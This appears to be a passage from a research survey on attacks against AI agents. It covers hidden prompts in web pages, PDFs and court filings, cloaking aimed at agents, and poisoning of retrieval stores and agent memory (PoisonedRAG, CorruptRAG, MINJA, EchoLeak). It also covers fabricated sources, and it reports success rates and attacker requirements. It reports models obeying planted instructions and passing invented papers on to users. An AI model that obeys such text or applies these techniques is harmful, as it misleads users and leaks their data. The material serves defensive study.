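*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a small test by one person, using a fake council page about bin collections, published briefly in September 2026, and a home system of AI agents that answered questions about it. The page contained six instructions for AI assistants. Five were hidden from people in a comment, a switched-off block, white text, an image description and a one-pixel element, and the sixth was a visible note. Together, the instructions asked the assistant to write a file, run a command, create a task, email out configuration files, start another agent and tell the user that the £52 subscription was free.

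The text extractor kept only ordinary page text, so it dropped the comment and the image description. It passed on the other four, and its output did not distinguish them from the collection days.

Saxton asked about the bins from a phone, through a run set up like a scheduled job, and through a research agent that could run commands and send email. Each time, the AI gave the right price and collection days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and carried out none of them. Saxton then checked for new files, tasks, emails and agents, and found none.

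This is one person's trial of one page on one system. The instructions were also fairly easy to recognise, since a question about bins gives an assistant no reason to email configuration files. Saxton relies on software outside the model to enforce limits, rather than on this result, because another page will use different wording.

### Cloaking aimed at agents

All the methods described so far put the hidden text in the copy of the page that everyone receives, so anyone who inspects the code can find it. With cloaking, the server sends different content depending on who requests the page.

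*A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes how a malicious server could recognise an AI agent and send it a different page from the harmless one that people and security scanners get. Many agents include their name in each request. Others can be recognised by traces of browser-automation software, network addresses that belong to data centres, or behaviour such as filling in a form instantly.

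Zychlinski tried this on a private website that showed people documentation for programmers but showed agents a page with instructions to prove their identity using a secret key stored on the user's computer. The attack succeeded against the coding tool Cursor with all three models tested: Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Zychlinski does not report how many times each model was tested, and all three date from 2025. Franklin and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that malicious websites can detect and trap agents. The test shows that the method is feasible, but not that anyone is using it.

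The best evidence on actual use comes from Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*. In October 2026, they requested pages from 4,705 popular websites using the names of various AI agents and other bots, and compared the replies with what a Chrome browser received at nearly the same moment. Requests using the name ChatGPT-User returned the same page as Chrome on 74% of the sites, a refusal on 21% and an altered page on 5%. Requests using an unknown bot name also returned altered pages on 2.9% of the sites, so most of the alterations had little to do with AI.

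Chen and colleagues found only four sites that addressed AI systems in text they left out of the version sent to browsers. Two served documentation written for coding agents, and one added an introduction for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, sent AI visitors a page containing a bank's sponsored text, which it did not send to ordinary browsers or Google's search crawler. An assistant could therefore repeat an advertisement as news, and the user would be unable to see where it came from.

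The method may have undercounted cloaking for two reasons. An attacker's own site would seldom rank among the most popular, although the researchers also sampled about 2,000 lower-ranked sites. Their requests also used agents' names but did not come from the network addresses that AI companies publish for those agents, so a server that checks addresses could have identified the requests as fake. When the researchers had Anthropic's real page fetcher request 180 pages that had refused their imitation of it, it received 77% of them, which suggests that most of the refusals were aimed at visitors who couldn't prove their identity. A careful attacker could use the same address check to show a malicious page only to genuine agents.

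Chen and colleagues also point out that users don't see the pages a site cloaks to deceive agents, because the agent reads the page for them and gives them only an answer. When a site cloaked its pages to deceive a search engine, the user eventually clicked through and could notice that the page was not as promised.

### Hidden text in scientific papers

Documents have the same gap between what people see and what software reads. A PDF can contain a text layer, which stores the characters, while the screen shows an image drawn from the file. White text on a white page is invisible on the screen but stays in the text layer.

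In July 2025, the press reported that researchers had hidden instructions in their manuscripts to obtain favourable reviews from reviewers who delegated the work to an AI system. Some commentators defended them because many conferences forbid reviewers to paste papers into a chatbot, and the hidden text affects only those who do. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) describes an earlier case from March 2023, when the researcher Arvind Narayanan used hidden text on a personal web page to make Bing Chat give false information.

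Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested whether hidden text survives conversion and whether it works. White and tiny text reached ChatGPT, the extraction tool PyMuPDF and the document reader Mistral OCR when they were given the PDF. It did not reach Mistral OCR when the tool was given an image of the page, nor did it reach Google's Gemini service, which appears to read pages as images. This contradicts a claim in *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), an alert from the law firm Harris Beach Murtha, that optical character recognition (OCR) picks up text of any colour. OCR can't read white letters on white paper from an image. The confusion could arise because a product with "OCR" in its name may still use the PDF's text layer.

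In the main experiment, Keuper had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. Each model reviewed the papers in three versions, one with no planted text, one with a sentence that praised the paper and asked for high scores, and one with a sentence that criticized it and asked for low scores. The table shows, for four of the models, the share of papers each one rated borderline accept or better. Human reviewers gave such ratings 43% of the time.

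| Model | No planted text | Favourable text | Unfavourable text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |

The unfavourable sentence gives the clearest evidence of control, because it made five of the ten models go from accepting more than half of the papers to accepting none. The favourable sentence often could change little, because most models already accepted nearly every paper. Three models hardly reacted to either sentence, but they may have been poor at following any instructions, since they also gave scores that did not exist on the review form in 56% to 70% of their reviews.

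Keuper inserted the sentence directly before the converted paper, so every model received it. In a real attempt, the hidden text would also have to survive the reviewer's software. Two small tests suggest that authors who hid text gained less than these numbers imply. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of the real hidden instructions. The model still listed weaknesses, and its review was already positive without the hidden text. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* reports that such instructions did not change the output when the reviewer explicitly asked for criticism.

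ICLR has since banned manipulative planted instructions for its 2026 conference.

### Job applications and court filings

There is less evidence about job applications. Khodayari and colleagues found a few dozen instructions planted on public web pages to make AI screening systems favour a candidate. They didn't study the CVs that applicants send to employers, so their findings can't show how common the practice is. Some employers also plant instructions in application forms, asking any AI system that fills in the form to reveal itself.

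In a Connecticut case, Matthew Elliott, who was suing a medical company without a lawyer, filed a motion on July 24, 2026 that contained hidden instructions to AI systems. According to *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026), the text was white and in three-point type. It instructed any AI model that processed the document to agree with the filing and to help reverse a decision that had gone against Elliott. The court noticed unusual blank spaces in the document and found the text there.

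The judge, Walter Spader, wrote that the court does not use AI to process filings, so the instructions had no model to influence there. Opposing lawyers might have been a more realistic target, because Harris Beach Murtha notes that they now routinely run incoming documents through AI tools. None of the accounts reports that a model obeyed the text.

Elliott called the text an "audit" of the court's systems. He argued that it could do no harm, because nobody would notice the instruction if the court used no AI, and the instruction would reveal the AI if the court did use it. This leaves out the possibility that a model would obey without anyone noticing. Spader wrote that anything meant to influence a decision must be said openly, where the other side can answer it, so his objection applied whether or not the attempt worked. Elliott had also hidden more messages after the court's warning,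 and he described them as a joke. Spader withdrew Elliott's right to file electronically, so Elliott must now bring every document to the clerk's office on paper.

Spader found no American decision on the subject and turned to a case from a Brazilian labour court. The court's own AI system flagged a hidden instruction to apply only superficial scrutiny, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*. Sofia (2026), in *Justiça dos EUA cita caso brasileiro sobre tentativa de manipular inteligência artificial*, puts the lawyers' fine at 84,000 reais, or about $16,000. Maia (2026), in *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*, reports that in a later Brazilian case a Supreme Court justice fined a lawyer 5,000 reais for the same practice.

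Courts can't count on AI tools to catch every prompt injection hidden in a filing. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) mentions informal tests by lawyers in which some models flagged the hidden text and others did not.

### Why attackers may not need to hide anything

Attackers hide text to keep it from people, such as the judge reading a filing or the owner of a site where an attacker has posted a comment. A model can follow the text whether or not it is hidden, and often no such person is looking. A user who asks an agent for an answer may never open the pages it read, and an attacker who owns the site has no moderator to avoid. In Zychlinski's test, the request for a secret key was the main content of the page that the agents received.

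Some sites openly give AI systems instructions. Chen and colleagues found that 17% of the domains they examined publish llms.txt, a file meant for language models that anyone can open. On about 70 sites, the file included instructions on how to describe the site, which of its pages to prefer to outside sources or which of its products to recommend. The researchers asked six open models questions whose answers these instructions might affect. Every model's answers matched the instructions more often when the file included them than when the researchers had removed them, even with a warning that the content was untrusted.

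Hiding text can also draw attention to it when it might otherwise pass as ordinary content. A visible sentence praising a product could be honest, but the same sentence in three-point white type is hard to explain innocently. The blank space in Elliott's filing made the court look closer. Software can look for hidden text by comparing what a document displays with what a program extracts from it. *CrackedPDFs* describes a detector, PhantomLint, that does this for PDFs and web pages.

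The two versions can differ even without an attack, because honest pages contain image descriptions and labels for screen readers, and many pages change from one visit to the next. When Chen and colleagues compared two ordinary Chrome visits without allowing for such changes, 7.2% of the sites appeared to treat the two visitors differently. The comparison also misses lies in the visible text, because the person and the model read the same words.

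## Poisoned entries in document stores and agent memory

Agents read stored documents and notes as well as the open web. A company's assistant may answer questions from a store of manuals, policies and old emails, and a personal assistant may keep notes about its user from one conversation to the next. Text planted in either place can affect answers for months. It may also look more trustworthy than a stranger's web page because it is among the company's own files or in the assistant's notes about the user.

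### How a document store supplies passages

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software first splits each document into passages, often of about 100 words, so that the system can pick out just the relevant part. An embedding model then turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding. When a question arrives, the system turns it into an embedding too and scores every passage by how close its embedding is to the question's. It then puts the *k* highest-scoring passages into the model's context along with the question. Researchers typically set *k* to five or ten.

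A common score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

$$S(Q,T)=\frac{q\cdot t}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

Here *q* is the embedding of the question *Q*, and *t* is the embedding of the passage *T*. The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two embeddings and adds up the results. The bottom divides by the lengths of both embeddings, so only their directions matter. A score of 1 means they point in the same direction. Some systems skip the division and use the top alone, which is called the dot product.

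Suppose an employee asks how long they have to submit a travel expense claim, and an attacker has planted one of the million passages in the company's store. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this invented example uses two. The question's embedding is (0.8, 0.6) and the planted passage's is (0.6, 0.8). Every embedding has length 1, so each score is just the top of the fraction. The planted passage scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.

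| Passage | Embedding | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted note giving a 90-day deadline | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.96 | 1 |
| Official policy giving a 30-day deadline | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 | 2 |
| Guide to booking business trips | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.80 | 3 |
| Notice about canteen prices | (0.00, 1.00) | 0.60 | 4 |
| 999,996 passages on other subjects | Various | Below 0.60 | 5 and lower |

If *k* is three, the model reads the planted note, the official policy and the booking guide. The planted note is one millionth of the store but a third of what the model reads. Another million passages on other subjects wouldn't change this, because they would score too low to reach the top three. The planted note would drop out only if three other passages scored above 0.96. A large store therefore offers little protection unless it has several good passages on the exact question.

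### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions that a planted text must meet. The retrieval condition is that the text scores high enough to be one of the *k* passages the model reads. The generation condition is that the text, once read, makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer.

Comparison tests by Zou and colleagues show why a poisoned text needs to both match the question and contain the false answer. On Natural Questions, a public set of questions with a store of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, texts that matched the question but contained no false answer made up almost all the passages the model read, but produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. Texts that contained the false answer but were not specially written to match the question made up about half the passages read and succeeded 69% of the time.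 PoisonedRAG's texts, designed to meet both conditions, succeeded 97% of the time.

For the main experiment, the researchers took 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three public question sets. They used GPT-4 to generate a wrong answer to each question, then planted five texts supporting it. The stores held between 2.7 and 8.8 million genuine passages. The RAG system read five passages per question and answered using PaLM 2, an older Google model. It gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO. The attacker in these tests knew nothing about the system's embedding model.

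The often-quoted success rate of about 90%, with five planted texts among millions, comes from tests in which the model read only five passages, so the planted texts did not have to outweigh millions of honest ones. They took 96%, 100% and 89% of the five places in the three question sets, which usually left the model little or no honest material to compare them with. When Zou and colleagues increased the number of passages, *k*, beyond five, honest passages filled the extra places and the success rate fell.

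Korn (2026) objects in *Architecture Matters* that tests like this don't show whether a model can reason about conflicting evidence, because they contain hardly any conflict. The objection is fair, but a real system that reads five passages would be just as exposed if an attacker could plant five texts on a question.

### CorruptRAG needs only one text

In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) limited the attacker to one planted text per question. They considered five unrealistic because planting that many takes work and makes detection more likely. They also designed their attack, CorruptRAG, to discredit the passages that support the correct answer, so that the model relies on the planted text instead.

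They tested two versions of CorruptRAG on the same three question sets with four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. The system again read five passages. CorruptRAG succeeded in 84% to 98% of cases, depending on the version, the model and the question set. PoisonedRAG succeeded in 52% to 83% of cases when the attacker could add only one text and did not know the embedding model.

One planted text can outweigh four genuine passages because many of those passages are on the right subject but don't contain the answer. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues checked 50 questions from Natural Questions on a clean system, they found that for most of them, fewer than three of the top five passages supported the correct answer. A planted text therefore often competes with only one or two passages that do. Increasing *k* from 5 to 30 barely reduced CorruptRAG's success, probably because most of the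 extra passages didn't answer the question either.

CorruptRAG's texts state falsehoods and give no commands. In one test, a language model that checked passages for signs of an attack caught 95% of the texts that contained planted instructions but only 10% of CorruptRAG's. It also wrongly flagged 20% of the clean passages in the CorruptRAG test, so making it stricter would probably have blocked even more of them.

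### Retests on stores with more correct passages

Attacks succeed less often when the store contains more correct material on the question. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 attacks on a shared set of systems in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Several of them also wrote the CorruptRAG paper. They used GPT-4o-mini and added correct passages to each store in two stages. The table shows how often two of the attacks succeeded on Natural Questions.

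| Store | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG, more fluent version |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 88% |
| With extra correct passages | 11% | 50% |
| With many extra correct passages | 3% | 20% |

PoisonedRAG did much worse than in the original experiment even before the researchers added anything. They think this is mostly because they used a different model, since PaLM 2 was no longer available.

The further decline matches the invented expense example. PoisonedRAG's texts made up 96% of the passages read in the original store, then 48%, then 19%. CorruptRAG's figures were similar. With five passages read per question, a single text could make up at most 20% of them, so the benchmark must have planted five CorruptRAG texts per question. Its results therefore don't test the claim that one text is enough.

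Zhang, Xin and colleagues describe adding correct passages as a simple and effective defence. It would be harder in practice, because the passages they added closely matched the questions under attack. A company can add such passages for its most common questions, but it can't predict every question an attacker might choose. Obscure questions would remain the most exposed, like data voids on the open web.

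### Retests on better-built systems

In the original experiments, planted texts entered the store as ready-made passages. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that split documents into passages themselves and then reorder the top-scoring passages with a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each passage. Rerankers give higher ranks to passages that make sense on their own and answer the question directly.

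PoisonedRAG's success rate with GPT-4o on Natural Questions fell from 88% on a basic system to 13% on one that splits texts and reranks the results. The success rates of two newer attacks fell from over 90% to 15% and 32%. Splitting can cut a planted text into fragments that match the question less well, and the reranker may then reject them.

But Nie and colleagues also designed an attack for this kind of system, and it succeeded 92% of the time in the same test. Across three question sets and six models, its success rate was between 89% and 96%. It was less effective with smaller passages, but still succeeded roughly 70% to 86% of the time when the system split documents into 128-character pieces. Splitting and reranking therefore stop attacks that don't anticipate them, but offer much less protection against an attacker who does. The attacker also needs to know more than in PoisonedRAG,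 because the main version of the attack assumes access to open models from the same family as the system's reranker.

Korn asked a different question, which was whether a system can resist a planted text after retrieving it. The experiment used 921 factual questions, one planted text per question and the same 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. Korn kept only questions for which an ordinary search would return at least one passage with the correct answer, so the model always had honest evidence available. All four systems used GPT-5-mini:

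- The basic system read the ten best passages and answered.
- The agent could search repeatedly and rephrase its own queries.
- The debate system gave each of the ten passages to a separate copy of the model, and the copies then argued about the answer.
- The recursive system wrote code to search and compare about 2,600 passages, including every passage from the relevant Wikipedia articles.

The table shows how often each system gave the attacker's answer, counting only questions for which it retrieved the planted text and which it could answer correctly without that text. The ordinary false passage stated the wrong answer in the style of an encyclopedia.

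| System | Ordinary false passage | CorruptRAG text |
|---|---|---|
| Basic RAG | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agent with repeated searches | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The ordinary false passage matters for organisations with no attacker to worry about, because an outdated policy or a careless wiki edit could have the same effect. When the basic system retrieved the passage, it adopted the error about half the time. But the systems that read ten passages at a time retrieved the ordinary passage for only about 61.5% of questions, whereas all four systems retrieved CorruptRAG's text almost every time.

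Searching repeatedly nearly halved CorruptRAG's success, perhaps because the agent could check one passage against others. Zou and colleagues found a similar effect: an agent that could decide when to search gave the attacker's answer to 72%, 58% and 52% of questions from the three sets, compared with 97%, 99% and 91% for the basic system. An agent still needs to be able to find reliable information, which Korn's choice of questions guaranteed.

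The recursive system did best, but it also had far more unpoisoned evidence, since its planted text was one of about 2,600 passages instead of one of ten. Korn acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of reading more from the effect of comparing passages with code. The debate system is harder to judge because it gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without an attack. Korn's version differed from the original design, so the result may not be a fair test of debate in general.

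These results come from one model, and Korn didn't adapt the planted texts to each system. Nie and colleagues' results suggest that adapting them could make a large difference.

A defence can also do well in tests by detecting a feature of the planted texts that a real attacker could leave out. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) examined 21 published evaluations of defences against store poisoning. At least eight used planted texts with a wording pattern that PoisonedRAG's code adds, and five others used texts with a different giveaway, such as unusual length or repetition. When Kumar and Sahaym removed the wording pattern from PoisonedRAG's texts, their version of one published filter missed 76% of them, up from 19%.

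### What the attacker must know

PoisonedRAG's attacker can't read the store or query the model, and doesn't need to know how the system computes embeddings, but must know which question to target. CorruptRAG's attacker must also know the correct answer, which is usually easy to find for factual questions like those in these tests.

Poisoned entries often work even when the attacker doesn't know the exact wording of a question. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase each question before the system searched the store, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. CorruptRAG's two versions still succeeded in about 90% of cases on Natural Questions. This makes sense because embeddings represent meaning, so two phrasings of the same question will usually score similarly against a passage.

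Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that attacks were less effective against a conversational system that rewrites each question using everything the user has said so far. The attacker prepares a text for one question, but the system's search also depends on the rest of the conversation.

Nearly all these experiments also used questions with one short, correct answer, because the results are easy to score. They give little evidence about requests such as "help me choose a supplier", where a planted text could influence the answer without determining it. They also can't show whether a user would notice a wrong answer. The attacker's answers were random alternatives to facts that many people could check, whereas someone asking about an unfamiliar company policy may have no reason to doubt the reply.

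### What the attacker must be able to write to

Attackers also need a way to get text into the store. Zou and colleagues suggest Wikipedia, citing an estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of its articles. They tested a chatbot with 21 million passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the attack succeeded in 94% to 100% of cases without using any knowledge of the embedding model. But they added the planted texts directly to their own copy, whereas a real edit would have to stay on Wikipedia until someone copied the page into the store. Splitting the page into passages might also put planted sentences alongside honest ones, which could weaken the passage's match with the question.

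For a private store, the obvious attacker is an employee or contractor with permission to upload files. The Wikipedia experiments may be a better guide here, because whoever uploads a document controls exactly what it contains. But many systems also automatically collect text from sources that outsiders can write to, including email.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that can answer questions using its user's emails and files. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security revealed that an outsider could exploit the flaw by sending an employee an email containing planted instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send internal information to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click on anything. By the time of the disclosure, Microsoft had fixed the flaw and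 knew of no customers who had been attacked.

EchoLeak planted instructions rather than the falsehoods used in PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG, but all three attacks depend on the retrieval condition. The EchoLeak email had no effect until Copilot retrieved it as relevant to a question. The sender didn't need access to the company's document store because the company's software treated incoming mail as part of the store.

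### How a claim enters an agent's memory

An agent's memory is a store that the agent helps to write. According to Microsoft (2026), assistants save personal preferences, details of past work, and explicit instructions such as "always respond formally". The software puts these saved entries back into the model's context in later conversations.

Some agents also save past tasks and their solutions, and retrieve similar ones as examples for new tasks. This is close to ordinary RAG, and Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that attacks designed for document stores worked on such agents with only small changes.

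Memory adds a step to the attack, because the agent has to save the planted claim as well as read and later retrieve it. Once saved, the claim can be harder to recognise as suspicious, because a document normally has a file name and perhaps an author, while a memory entry may be a single sentence with no record of its source. The model may then treat a sentence from a stranger's web page as something its user said.

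In 2023, Greshake and colleagues demonstrated an attack that planted instructions in saved data. A saved falsehood can be harder to notice, because it may have no effect until the user asks about the subject.

### Forcepoint's travel example

In August 2026, the security vendor Forcepoint published a threat model for what it calls persistent memory poisoning. A threat model describes how an attack could work and what it would need, but doesn't by itself show that anyone has carried it out. In Forcepoint's main example, described in TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, an assistant reads a web page about travel disruption. Hidden text near the bottom claims that ABC Travel Support is the official provider for emergency bookings. The assistant's text extractor doesn't separate hidden text from visible text, so the assistant saves the claim as a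 fact about how the user's organisation arranges travel. When the user's flight is cancelled a month later, the assistant recommends ABC Travel Support.

Most of the steps are plausible. The least certain is saving the claim to memory, because the assistant has to treat something on a public web page as a fact worth remembering about one particular organisation. TechRadar reports that researchers have demonstrated memory poisoning against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, but gives no success rates for these products.

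Forcepoint proposes that agents record where each memory came from and whether the user confirmed it, along with a risk score. Wording meant to influence future behaviour would raise the score, as would an unfamiliar supplier or website. If a new claim contradicted a saved one, the agent would ask the user before replacing it. In the travel example, this check would help if the assistant had already saved the organisation's real travel provider. Otherwise, there would be no contradiction to find, and the defence would depend on the risk score.

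### MINJA and shared memory

The best-known experiment on poisoning agent memory is MINJA (Memory Injection Attack), presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. The attacker only sends the agent questions, as any other user would, and can't open or edit its memory. The agent saves records of these exchanges and later uses them as examples. According to TechRadar, MINJA got its records into memory more than 95% of the time and achieved the attacker's goal more than 70% of the time, across GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B.

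These figures are weak evidence about web pages, because MINJA's attacker talks to the agent directly. The attack can harm other people only if the agent shares one memory among several users. An assistant that keeps a separate memory for each person would still be exposed to poisoned pages, as in Forcepoint's example, but not to another user's questions. The three models are also old. TechRadar cites a January 2026 paper on agents that handle health records, which warns that MINJA's results came from idealised conditions and that researchers know little about how well such attacks work in realistic systems.

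### Companies writing themselves into memory

Microsoft's February 2026 report has the clearest evidence that people are trying to poison memory outside the laboratory. Over 60 days, its researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 31 companies using 50 different prompts to try to plant promotional claims in an assistant's memory, a practice Microsoft calls "AI recommendation poisoning". The companies were all real businesses, including a security vendor, and came from more than a dozen industries, such as health, finance and legal services.

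The prompts typically sit behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts included whole passages of marketing copy for the assistant to save. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that make these buttons easy to add to a website. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to get cited more often by AI assistants.

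The planted text reaches the assistant as a request from the user, who clicked the button but probably never read the full prompt. This is more like someone unknowingly pasting a hidden instruction into a chatbot than like Forcepoint's example, where the assistant finds the text in a page it has fetched. A defence that treats only fetched pages as untrusted would miss the planted request.

Microsoft counted attempts but doesn't report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the claims or whether any recommendation changed as a result. Its example of a saved memory that lists a website as a trusted source comes from a demonstration with a fictional site. Microsoft also notes that success varies between assistants and has changed over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviour in Copilot. The practice may be more common than 50 prompts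 suggest, because searching email traffic would miss website buttons whose links nobody emailed.

The report opens with a hypothetical finance chief who commits millions to a cloud supplier, whose name is fictitious, weeks after clicking one of these buttons. Microsoft follows the story with the words "This isn't a thought experiment", and companies are in fact trying to plant this kind of recommendation. Users can find and delete such entries in their assistant's memory settings, but they would need a reason to check.

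## False claims planted without any instruction

A developer can look for signs that an agent has followed a planted instruction by checking for actions its user did not ask for. This check does not catch planted falsehoods, because the agent still does the task it was given. Suppose a user asks which flood barrier performs best, and the agent finds a page of invented test results and reports them. The agent has searched, read and summarised as requested, but its answer is wrong. The page also contains no command for a filter to find, which is why the checking model in the CorruptRAG tests missed most of the planted falsehoods. To catch the invented results, software would need evidence that they are untrue or that their source is unreliable.

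Training models to distrust everything they read would be a poor fix, because developers give them search tools partly to stop them answering from faulty memory. A model that defers to its sources makes up less, but is easier to deceive with fake sources. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "Grounding Paradox".

### Invented search results and invented papers

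Zhan and colleagues built software that alters an agent's search results before the agent receives them. Their experiments therefore measure what agents do with a fabricated source, not how likely agents are to find one.

In one experiment, agents searched for evidence on 150 claims and judged whether each was true. Each search returned ten passages, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written up to five of them to support the wrong verdict. The five models tested all date from 2024. Their verdicts were wrong 7.9% of the time with no fabricated passages, 40.2% with one, 55.8% with three and 57.9% with five. The last three figures exclude cases where the agent declined to give a verdict.

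In the other experiment, agents reviewed the research on a topic using a copy of a real academic index with 9,878 papers. The researchers added invented papers to the search results. The references in each one led to more invented papers and eventually back to the start, so an agent could waste effort following them in a loop without believing anything false.

The researchers then repeated both experiments on five models from late 2025 and early 2026, with about 100 runs per model. The table shows the results when five of the ten passages were fabricated, and the share of runs in which the agent entered the loop.

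| Generation | Model | Wrong verdicts | Entered the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 25.3% |
| 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 55.3% | 5.6% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 58.0% | 94.6% |
| 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | 74.7% |
| 2024 | Qwen2.5 72B | 76.2% | 96.1% |
| 2025–26 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| 2025–26 | GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| 2025–26 | Qwen3.5 397B | 46.5% | 99.0% |
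| 2025–26 | Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% |
| 2025–26 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% |

The newer models gave fewer wrong verdicts, but they were no better at avoiding invented papers. Llama 3's low figure in the last column is misleading, because the model opened a paper and followed its references in only 8 of 450 runs, and it entered the loop in 7 of those. Without Llama 3, the average entry rate is about 73% in both generations. Claude's rate more than doubled, but the older Claude often stopped before following any references. When the older model did follow them, it entered the loop 51% of the time, so the rate may have risen just because the newer model does more research.

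The table gives little support for the claim in the paper's abstract that resistance to one attack often increases vulnerability to the other. Among the 2024 models that used their tools, Claude did best and Qwen did worst on both measures. Among the newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 were the best two on both.

Some agents also passed the invented papers on to the user. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 listed a fabricated survey among the key papers on a well-known method for training neural networks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet pointed out that the original paper on the method was missing from its search results and relied on its training instead.

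These agents could consult only the altered search results. An agent on the open web can search further, and doing so helped in Korn's tests on a document store.

### What makes a claim convincing

Repetition helps, but an attacker doesn't need much of it. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the first fabricated passage had most of the effect, and going from three passages to five added only about two percentage points. The earlier test on Gemini 3 Flash suggests that the sources also need to look separate from each other.

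An authoritative tone mattered less than Zhan and colleagues expected. They wrote the fabricated passages in three styles. A neutral style like that of a news agency produced wrong verdicts 54.8% of the time, compared with 42.4% for a formal style full of citations and statistics and 36.9% for an informal rumour. The neutral style worked best on all five models. The researchers suggest that training has made models less likely to accept text obviously written to persuade, but they did not test this explanation. In one example, a short, plain passage about a New Zealand law, with no wording that a filter would have flagged as unusual, led GPT-4o to judge a false claim about the law true with high confidence.

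Citations did not make the formal passages more convincing than the neutral ones. With invented papers, agents entered the loop in 55.4% of runs when the papers seemed to come from leading publications, 53.5% when they seemed to come from lesser ones, and 26.4% when they had obvious faults, such as a publication that does not exist. Plausible credentials may therefore serve attackers about as well as impressive ones.

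Cautious wording can also make agents distrust honest sources. Agents wrongly rejected true claims 14.5% of the time when the text used phrases such as "results suggest", and 6.8% of the time when it sounded certain. Cautious wording hardly helped them spot false claims. The effect on true claims came almost entirely from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and each model's figures appear to rest on only about 15 claims, so this is weak evidence.

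All these factors matter less in a data void, where a single page may be enough.

### The BBC's hot dog champion

In the BBC's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026), the reporter Thomas Germain describes planting a false claim online in February 2026. Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for a personal website. The article ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, based on a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Germain came first, followed by some invented reporters and some real ones who had agreed to take part. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results were repeating the ranking to people who asked about the subject. The Donut's *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude was not fooled.

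The article contained no instructions to AI systems and had almost no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that Google's data showed essentially no search interest in the topic. Germain also had an existing website, an advantage that made a large difference with Gemini in the experiment by Guerra and colleagues. That experiment is better evidence of how often such pages succeed than a reporter's informal test.

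There is little sign that the companies fixed the underlying weakness. The Donut reported on February 24 that the trick still worked on AI Overviews. The next day, a reader commenting on Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) quoted an answer from Grok, xAI's chatbot, that called the hoax article a deliberate fake. But by then Germain and several news outlets had published accounts of the hoax. A search would have found those accounts as well as the original page, so a chatbot could give a better answer without any change to how it judges sources.

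### The dispute over the Pravda network

The longest-running argument about planted falsehoods concerns the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the network in February 2024. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that the network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites had only 955 visitors a month. Riddle adds that Viginum found systematic efforts to insert links to the sites into Wikipedia articles, which could lead search engines to treat the sites as more authoritative.

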